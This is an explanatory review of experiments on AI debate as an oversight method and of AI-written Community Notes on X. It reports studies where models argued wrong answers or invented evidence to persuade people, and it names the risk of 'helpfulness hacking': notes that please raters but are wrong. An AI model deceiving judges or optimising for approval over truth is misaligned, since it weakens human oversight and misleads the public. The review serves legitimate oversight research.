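Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let judges read the texts being debated, which were science fiction stories of about 27,700 characters. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. In each round, each debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software verified as genuine. A round therefore revealed at most 1.8% of the story. As in Ought's 2019 game, the judge could rely on the quotations but on little else.

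The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. For comparison, the researchers ran consultancies, in which a single adviser had twice as much space per round.

Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. The researchers' analysis of the mistakes suggests why an opponent helps. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the adviser had obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have quoted. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 33%, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so the debaters could not answer the judge's final reasoning.

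Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. They suggested that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at deceiving a judge as a consultant or at arguing as a debater. The comparisons were also imperfect. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, so judges may have been more practised in some conditions than in others.

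*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stronger AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model selected the one most likely to persuade. Debates lasted three rounds and 900 words, and software checked the quotations. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts.

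These judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with consultancy and 88% with debate. In earlier research, people who could read the text scored 89% on a similar set of questions. Consultancy raised accuracy by 18 points even though the consultant was wrong half the time, and adding an opponent raised it by another 10, so much of the benefit came from hearing from anyone who had read the story.

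Khan and colleagues also used AI models as judges to test the effect of more persuasive speakers. Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate in consultancy, because it helped advisers arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. In debate it made judges more accurate, because the side arguing for the right answer gained more.

### Why the results differ

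| Study | Who argued | Human judges | Judge's access to the text | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People, two rounds | 16 | Story, for up to five minutes, and quotations | 72.2% | 74.8% without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | People, until the judge stopped | 19 | Quotations only | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models, three rounds | 21 | Quotations only | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% unaided |

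The first study differed from the other two in debate length, quotation checking and access to the text, so the table can't show how much each difference mattered. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the text, while the later experiments tested whether an opposing speaker helps a judge who knows only what the speakers reveal.

Length probably made some difference, since a third of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates came from judges who stopped early. Genuine quotations can't explain the advantage of debate over consultancy, because judges had them in both. But they make debate possible when the text is hidden, because without them a judge could not tell whether the story mentions bounty hunters or the debater made them up.

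The strongest evidence that the hidden text matters comes from experiments without people. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer at random. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate was little better than having the judge answer alone, according to the summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. It could even lower accuracy if the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

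Debate therefore seems to help mainly by giving judges information they lack. This suggests it could help a rater who must judge a sub-answer without its source, provided that someone with the source argues against the sub-answer.

### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Raters often have opinions about the subjects of real questions, which is rarely the case with a science fiction story they haven't read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested how people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate led to more accurate verdicts in both groups, and the benefits were clearest for people with mainstream views. When those people were wrong both before and after a session, consultancy raised their confidence about twice as much as debate did.

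Carro, Mester and colleagues tested less familiar subjects in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government had supported exploratory research and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

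The 507 participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that reliable supersonic aircraft had been built or that they had not. About half chose the false one. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or talked to a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the supersonic debate, one side cited Concorde's passenger service. The other replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", which sounds reasonable to somebody who already believes there were no such aircraft.

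With debate, the share of correct judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. These results are hard to compare because the two groups started ten points apart. The consultancy group included more people with the right general belief, but this explains only about two of those points. Most of the gap came from people with the wrong general belief, of whom 20% in the debate group and 37.5% in the consultancy group began with the right specific answer.

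A group that starts below 50% can improve just by guessing again, so looking at who changed their minds is more informative. The counts in the next table come from the researchers' percentages. The last column adds two other groups, who read a debate and gave a verdict in the same way before discussing it.

| | Consultancy | Debate | All three debate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 80 | 92 | 324 |
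| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% | 48.5% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% | 58.6% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |

With consultancy, people who started right were about as likely to change their minds as people who started wrong, as one would expect if they tended to follow an adviser who was right half the time. With debate, people who started wrong were much more likely to change their minds than those who started right. The difference in starting points therefore doesn't explain away the benefit of debate.

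The benefit is modest, however. Tossing a coin for each of the 92 verdicts would do at least as well as the main debate group about one time in eleven. The result for all 324 judges is much harder to attribute to chance, but their accuracy rose by only 10 points, not 16. Confidence was a poor guide to these gains. It rose more with consultancy (from 57 to 73 out of 100), where accuracy didn't improve, than in the main debate group (from 58 to 68).

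To test whether reading a debate had taught them something general, another 89 people were asked a question about a different aspect of the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, but 50% was within the margin of error.

Weaker AI judges mostly didn't benefit from debate. When the researchers didn't assign them any belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant. The small model Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models learned little from the debates because they already knew many of the facts. This fits the reading experiments but doesn't explain why the small model did so much worse.

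The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have experts check them. The questions also depended on knowing a fact, not on following a long argument, so the results may not apply to sub-answers that are hard to reason about.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups of judges did better. After the experiment, they sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. Majority verdicts were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy was 45.8% before the debate and 65.3% after it, the highest figure for any of the human groups.

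These gains look larger than those of individuals partly because the groups started lower. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, 58.6% of individuals were right after the debate. If their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right about 63% of the time, which is close to what the researchers found. Voting therefore added about four percentage points but took three times the work. Weighting the votes by confidence made only two more of the 72 groups correct.

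Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. When judges were at least 85 out of 100 confident after a debate, 75% of their judgements were right. But only 28% of judgements reached that level of confidence, so somebody would still have to deal with the rest.

Discussion did not clearly improve people's accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. In another, each person discussed the question with two AI models, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

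Discussion made some AI panels less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. The copies tended to adopt the majority's answer, and those with the right answer did so more often than those with the wrong one. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, but the researchers had also given these judges different personalities, so they can't tell which kind of variety helped.

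### When presentation changes the verdict

Debate is supposed to favour the truth because false claims should be harder to defend. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how much style alone can help a side, right or wrong. They used four detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story.

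The researchers then rewrote only one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, for example by adding jargon or making the speeches longer. The rewriting favoured the accuser of the culprit in some debates and the accuser of the innocent suspect in others. Each of 369 people read one debate and decided who was guilty, with a small bonus for being right.

Overall, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would win the original debate half the time would win about 59% of the time with its own speeches altered and about 41% with its opponent's altered.

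Some of the changes affected substance as well as style. The longer speeches included an extra supporting reason, and some of the other altered speeches contained logical fallacies. The researchers kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and moved none away, so the average effect of such changes without this selection is probably smaller. But a debater who trains or practises against a judge would also keep whatever works, so the selected debates may fairly represent what a judge would face.

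Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while Liu and colleagues found that persuasive style helped either side. The results may differ because Khan and colleagues' debaters could become more persuasive by choosing better quotations, and the side with the right answer has more good quotations to choose from. Liu and colleagues mostly held the evidence fixed, so changing a speech could improve little except its style.

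### An adviser who is always wrong

People who ask a chatbot for advice usually hear no opponent contradict it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an adviser who keeps misleading them.

Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. The students knew only that their adviser might not always be correct.

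In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, and the table shows how often it persuaded them. The first two rows cover questions the student had been unsure about, where the model argued for the right answer about half the time. The last two cover questions the student had answered correctly with about 95% confidence, so the model always argued for the wrong answer.

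| Final question | Student learned the right answer after each conversation | Persuaded, if the model had always been right before | Persuaded, if the model had always been wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers trusted a consistently wrong model much less, though it still persuaded most of those who were unsure. Without this feedback, four wrong answers in a row had no clear effect, because the difference between 38% and 48% could be chance.

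Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. In the experiment with confident students, others saw only a message stating which answer was correct, with no reasons. The message changed 17% of students' answers, while conversations changed 42%. On the first question discussed, which students had answered confidently, the model won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions that students were unsure about, it was no more persuasive when it argued for the truth.

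Raters of sub-answers are usually in the same position as the students without feedback. A sub-answer they accept becomes part of a larger answer, and nobody tells them later whether it was right, so they may keep trusting a contributor who is wrong every time. The occasional deep evaluations in Ought's market would help if the raters could see the results.

### Finding the point to check

Two studies from 2026 suggest how debate could make judging easier, but both used only AI judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a critic agreed or disagreed with a model's solution to a coding or logic problem. Debate lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy in the three model pairs where the critic was more accurate than the judge and the judge checked the critic's objections.

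*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plain account by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal of their own research, gives an example of a useful objection. The task was to build a tree, a branching diagram in which every point except the root hangs from another point. The sizes of all its branches had to add up to a given total s. With n points, the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, reached when all the other points hang directly from the root. The root's branch then contains all n points, and each of the other n − 1 points is a branch of size 1.

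The proposed program rejected a total s only if it was smaller than n. The judge tried a few sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tried n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible total for n = 3 is 5, so the program should have rejected this input, but it didn't. The judge could then reject the program after checking one small case, without solving the whole problem.

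In another example, a program worked for every number except zero, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote out a table of checks, but the row for zero described a special rule the program didn't contain, and the judge confidently rejected the objection.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, let AI advisers narrow their own dispute. They used 620 very hard questions on which two AI models disagreed and one was right. In debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In the new method, both models tried to find the crux, the premise or step on which they disagreed, and each could adopt the other's answer. The models had up to five turns before a much weaker model gave its verdict.

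The judges were right 62.1% of the time on average with this method, 49.2% with debate and 57.0% when they read separate arguments from the two advisers. Without any advice, they were right 19.6% of the time. The advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges, who may learn more when the advisers openly disagree.

It is doubtful, though, that narrowing the dispute made the judge better at judging. The advisers ended up agreeing in at least 96% of cases, and one of the weak judges then accepted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. More than a third of those shared answers were wrong. The result mainly shows how often the advisers persuaded each other of the truth. The better adviser in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average before any discussion, so a judge who knew which adviser that was would have done slightly better by trusting it. Jiang and colleagues also assume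 that the advisers are honest.

### Sub-answers that nobody disputes

In the reading experiments, the researchers gave every answer an opponent. When people split a large question into hundreds of pieces, most sub-answers will probably have no opponent, because there isn't time to argue about them all. A rater may then take the lack of an objection as a sign that the sub-answer is right, as Jiang and colleagues' judge did when the advisers agreed.

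How strongly a lack of objections suggests that a sub-answer is right depends on the critic. Suppose 80 of 100 sub-answers are right, and a critic objects to 8 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones. Of the 78 undisputed sub-answers, 6 are wrong, or 8%. But if the critic makes most of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the sub-answers, it might still object to 8 right ones and only 5 wrong ones. Then 15 of the 87 undisputed sub-answers are wrong, or 17%, which is hardly better than the 20% without a critic.

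One remedy is to appoint an opponent for every sub-answer, but this could make judges less accurate when most sub-answers are right. In Carro and colleagues' three debate groups, 16% of the judges who started right changed to the wrong answer, and 35% of those who started wrong changed to the right one. If those rates held for a group in which 80% of judges started right, debate would mislead about 13 judges in every 100 and correct about 7, so accuracy would fall to 74%. Debate would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 69% started right. The rates come from people judging unfamiliar claims, and judges with good reasons for their first answer might be harder to mislead.

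A critic who is free to agree, as in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, would challenge fewer correct sub-answers. The rater would then rely on that critic to notice the incorrect ones.

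## Evidence from a system in use: AI-written notes on X

In most of these experiments, researchers recruited the raters and knew the right answers. On the social network X, volunteers judge AI-written work every day without known right answers to check against. Community Notes, which began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, lets users write short notes on posts they consider misleading. Other users rate each note, and X shows it publicly under the post only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Bots have also written notes since September 2025, but only people rate them. The system resembles the market for small contributions that Ought proposed, except that successful bots earn the right to write more notes rather than earning money.

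### Who writes and what raters see

To join Community Notes, people need six months' activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). At first they can only rate notes. They gain standing when their rating matches the note's final status and lose it when it doesn't, and they can write notes once they have enough standing. This rewards raters for predicting the group's verdict, whether or not that verdict is right.

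Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who help to run the bot programme at X, describe its rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new bot's 50 latest notes must pass three automatic checks, none of which tests whether the notes are true. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and a classifier must label at least 98% as not abusive. Enough of them must also score well on a model that predicts whether raters will think a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

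After that, a bot's daily limit depends on its hit rate, which is the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

Raters see the post, the note with its links, and a label if AI wrote the note. They don't see the work behind it. Li and Bakker (2026) describe that work for their own bot in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. One model, Grok 4 Fast, searches the web and X and returns a list of links with a short description of each. Another, GPT-5-mini, uses this list to decide whether the post needs a note and, if so, writes one of at most 280 characters. If Grok misdescribes a page, the mistake can end up in the note beside a genuine link.

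Raters can open the links and do their own research, so they have more evidence than a judge who can't see the source. But they can't tell what else the bot found, such as a source that supported the post.

### How the scoring rewards agreement

X's software counts a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It then looks for values that best explain all the ratings, using a formula given by Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*:

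predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is how favourably people rate notes in general, and iᵤ is how generous the rater is. The product fᵤ × fₙ is how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. The software estimates fᵤ from the rater's past ratings, and in practice fᵤ mostly reflects whether the rater leans left or right. The rest of the rating is iₙ, the note's helpfulness score.

A note appears publicly only if it scores at least 0.40, has a viewpoint value fₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and passes some further tests. The software also pulls scores towards zero. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that this has the same effect as giving every note about nine imaginary ratings that earn it no credit.

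In a hypothetical example, left-leaning raters have fᵤ = −1, right-leaning raters have fᵤ = +1, and all of them would rate an average note 0.3.

| Note | Left-leaning raters who said "helpful" | Right-leaning raters who said "helpful" | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 32 of 40 | 0.41 |
| B | 32 of 32 | 0 of 8 | 32 of 40 | 0.16 |
| C | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 0.26 |

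All three notes have an average rating of 0.8, but only note A reaches the threshold. Its average is 0.5 above the usual 0.3 on both sides, and the nine imaginary ratings reduce that difference to a score of 0.5 × 40/49, or 0.41. Note B has as many "helpful" ratings as A, but the software attributes most of its support to politics. Note C has the same balanced support as A but only 10 ratings, so its score is 0.5 × 10/19, or 0.26.

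Many real notes are in C's position. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that were still waiting for a verdict and had passed every main test except the score. A third had good enough ratings but too few of them.

The formula deals with correlated errors that are confined to one political side. For example, if left-leaning raters share a mistake that right-leaning raters don't, their votes alone can't get a note published. But a false statement that sounds reasonable to both sides raises a note's score just as a true one would, and more raters would only raise it further.

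### A field test with 1,614 AI notes

Li and Bakker ran their bot from November 2025 to January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of the same posts. The researchers analysed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were "helpful".

| Raters' leaning | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
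| Centre | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

After allowing for differences between individual raters and notes, Li and Bakker estimated that raters at the political centre scored AI notes 0.104 higher on the scale from 0 to 1, or about ten points. The advantage shrinks towards both extremes, and faster on the right. For a rater with viewpoint f, their equation gives it as:

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

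This falls to zero at f ≈ 0.55, so the equation implies that strongly right-leaning raters preferred human notes. A curve of this shape may fit poorly at the extremes, but support for AI notes was probably less broad than the averages suggest.

The AI notes' advantage was also smaller when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on a post. Raters scored the two notes equally in 71.0% of these comparisons, the AI note higher in 15.8%, and the human note higher in 13.2%.

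Li and Bakker then recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. Each note had only about eight such ratings, which is partly why both averages are so far below 0.40. With these scores, X would have shown 2.4% of the AI notes and 1.9% of the human notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why fewer AI notes reached the public

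On X itself, only 13.1% of the AI notes reached public display, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing, because bots could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. The scoring also penalises notes with few ratings, and the median AI note had 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the median human note.

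Their further checks support this explanation. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, 27.9% of AI notes and 27.0% of human notes reached the public. When people and the bot wrote within an hour of each other, 21.6% of AI notes and 22.8% of human notes did, though this comparison includes only 190 AI notes. Timing can therefore explain most of the gap, but even with similar exposure, AI notes weren't clearly more likely to reach the public.

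Other differences are harder to remove. A rater may have read a human note first and used it to judge the AI note. The AI label may also have influenced ratings in either direction. And the comparison includes only posts the bot wrote about. It skipped 29.0% of the posts it retrieved because they didn't seem to need a note, and people later wrote notes that reached the public on 7.8% of those. It skipped another 6.9% because it found too little evidence, and people later wrote notes that reached the public on 12.2% of those.

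### What a helpfulness rating measures

Raters can add tags to explain their verdicts. In the next table, the first two rows show how often raters chose a tag when they found a note at least somewhat helpful. The other rows cover ratings of "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful".

| Tag | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
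| Missing or unreliable sources | 21.8% | 26.5% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

Raters thus credited AI notes with better sources and more neutral language, but those who criticized a note called it incorrect about as often whether AI or a human had written it. The two kinds of note may still have differed in how many errors they contained, because AI notes had fewer critics and raters may not have noticed every error.

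The AI notes do seem to have cited better sources than the human notes. Li and Bakker looked up the cited websites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates how reliably sites report facts. The AI notes' sources averaged 3.48 out of 5, and the human notes' sources averaged 3.21. But only 58% of the AI notes' links and 38% of the human notes' links had ratings, and a reliable website may still not support what the note claims.

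Raters may also have responded to polished writing. The AI notes were longer, harder to read and scored lower for toxicity on a classifier. Adjusting for length, readability, toxicity, emotional tone and number of links reduced the AI advantage only from 0.104 to 0.088. These simple measures of style therefore explain little of the advantage, but they can't capture everything that makes a note convincing.

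Raters may give a note a low rating for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026, describes rejected notes that were accurate but missed the point. One correctly explained where a meme character came from, although the post was only a joke. The most common complaint in unfavourable ratings of AI notes was "Note not needed".

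### Missing checks by experts

No study appears to have asked experts whether the AI-written notes on X are accurate. Li and Bakker, R Street, and Miller and colleagues all measured raters' approval. R Street treats approval as a sign of quality and reports that raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes that got a verdict, compared with 68.5% of the human ones. Only about a fifth of AI notes got a verdict.

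The closest evidence concerns notes written before bots could take part. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matthew Allen and others in which 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes examined were entirely accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues' review of earlier research also found substantial agreement between contributors and professional fact-checkers. These results suggest that the system can work well with human writers, at least on subjects with plenty of authoritative sources, but they don't show how well raters catch a bot's mistakes.

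Experts have evaluated AI-written fact-checks outside the live system. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xinyi Zhou and others in which an automated system wrote notes of similar quality to human ones under certain circumstances. But volunteers on X hadn't selected those notes, so we can't tell from the result how many errors the volunteers miss. To measure that, experts would need to judge a random sample of AI notes, including those that never appeared.

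Two other sources give evidence that raters keep accurate notes from appearing. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election never reached the public. Renée DiResta, a researcher who runs a bot that writes notes about elections, describes a more recent example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). State officials and the Associated Press disputed claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. Both people and bots submitted notes on the claims, but none passed.

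Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the ratings company NewsGuard found that 93.1% of the false election claims it reviewed on X had no visible note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show how often someone had proposed a note that wasn't shown. Still, requiring agreement across political lines has a similar drawback to the near-veto rule, which rejected more than half of the true claims in Ought's film-review experiment.

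### Risks that the designers foresaw

Li and colleagues, a group of academics and members of X's Community Notes team, proposed AI note writers in 2025 but warned that a model trained to earn high helpfulness scores might learn to write notes that are persuasive and seemingly neutral but wrong. They called this "helpfulness hacking". They also warned that more capable models could assemble convincing evidence for nearly any claim, making errors harder for raters to spot.

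They suggested debate as a safeguard, with one AI system checking a note's sources and looking for counter-evidence while another defended the note. The automatic checks that Miller and colleagues describe remove notes that raters seem unlikely to approve, but they don't give raters arguments against the notes that remain.

The other main risk raised in the proposal was that bots would produce more notes than volunteers could rate. X could group nearly identical notes and ask people to rate only a few distinct ones, or reuse an approved note when the same claim appears in another post. Reuse saves work only if the software matches notes to posts correctly, and people might lose trust in the system if it attached notes where they weren't needed.

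Li and colleagues also feared that human writers would lose interest and that AI notes would all end up in the same inoffensive style. They proposed AI tools to help people write, and rewards for bots that try new approaches. To protect the ratings, they recommended checking that each account belongs to a different person and limiting the influence of coordinated groups.

### A bot trained on ratings

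The proposal also recommended training models on the volunteers' ratings, and X now does this with its own bot, the Community Writer. According to Miller and colleagues, two versions of Grok each write up to three drafts, and one of these versions was trained on what people had previously found helpful. The model used to test new bots picks the best draft from each version. Other models then estimate whether raters will approve the note and compare it with recent successes and failures.

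One filter comes closer to checking accuracy by comparing screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. For example, if a note claims that a photograph is old, the source must contain exactly the same photograph.

After submitting a note, the bot checks its ratings every minute and can delete the note after as few as three ratings if it seems unlikely to succeed. In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached the public, while using only 22% of the ratings.

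Training, draft selection and early deletion all favour notes that raters like. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training on approval made wrong answers more convincing. The effect may be weaker on X, where volunteers can take as long as they want and search the web. But Miller and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so the bot in their results could be right more often, better at pleasing raters, or both. Several of the filters are also versions of Grok and may make the same mistakes as the models that write the notes.

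Deleting notes can also make a bot look better. A note that the bot deletes early never gets a "not helpful" verdict, so a measure like R Street's would leave it out. Miller and colleagues avoid this by counting deleted notes as low-quality results.

On 42% of the posts with a publicly visible note, only AI writers had proposed notes. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note, found it helpful and decided not to write their own. That may be true of some people, but others may not have seen the post or may have missed an error in the note. So, as with undisputed sub-answers, the lack of an alternative is weak evidence that a note is right.

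An early analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, reported in Columbia Journalism Review, found that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10% of visible notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3%, according to the news site Indicator. DiResta reports that X itself runs the six dominant ones. A mistake built into one company's models could therefore appear in many notes, and the raters are the main independent check on it.

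### How AI notes use raters' time

In R Street's data, 71.5% of AI notes and 79.5% of human notes were still waiting for a verdict. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of waiting notes had fewer than ten ratings, and ten is effectively the minimum for public display.

So far, it has taken fewer ratings to get an AI note published than a human one. R Street found that AI notes received 304 ratings in total for every one that reached the public, while human notes received 908. AI notes were about twice as likely to appear, and each drew fewer ratings on average (about 55 compared with 81). These figures measure the effort needed to get a note approved, but they don't show how much effort it takes to check one properly.

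Bots still take up a lot of volunteers' time. Raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times in seven months. R Street estimates that this took 6,900 hours, assuming 90 seconds per rating.

The number of notes reaching the public each day rose by 86% in the first year that AI wrote notes, so the extra volume hasn't overwhelmed the system. But the system copes partly because bots abandon doubtful notes after a few ratings. An accurate note that its first three or four readers dislike may disappear before anyone else can judge it.

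### Drafts that raters help to revise

Since February 2026, raters have also been able to help improve some AI notes before publication. In X's Collaborative Notes, Grok writes a draft, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok selects which changes to make. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studies all 19,146 note versions written by early May, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

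About 40% of suggestions challenged a factual claim, and another 21% were about whether the post needed a note. Nearly half contained nothing that others could verify. Grok adopted 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of editorial changes, but only 1.2% of suggestions based on personal values.

Later versions had higher helpfulness scores than the first drafts, especially after many revisions, though scores often fell from one version to the next. De and colleagues conclude that human feedback made the notes more helpful. But X's software replaces badly rated drafts more readily than well-rated ones, and a draft with an unusually low score would probably be followed by a higher one even if the changes made no difference. The study had no comparison group of drafts that Grok revised without suggestions.

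De and colleagues also looked at 285 revisions to see which adopted suggestions came before the largest gains. Challenges to a draft's main claim tended to be followed by large gains, but suggestions with links or other verifiable evidence were followed by gains no larger than those after suggestions without it. Grok may have found the evidence itself after someone questioned a claim. Raters may also reward a more agreeable note whether or not its facts have improved, and the study didn't check accuracy separately.

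Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached the public, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. Each revision counts as a new note and has to collect ratings again, but only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions. About three-quarters of the posts with collaborative notes had no other note, so these posts may also have had few viewers or been hard to check.
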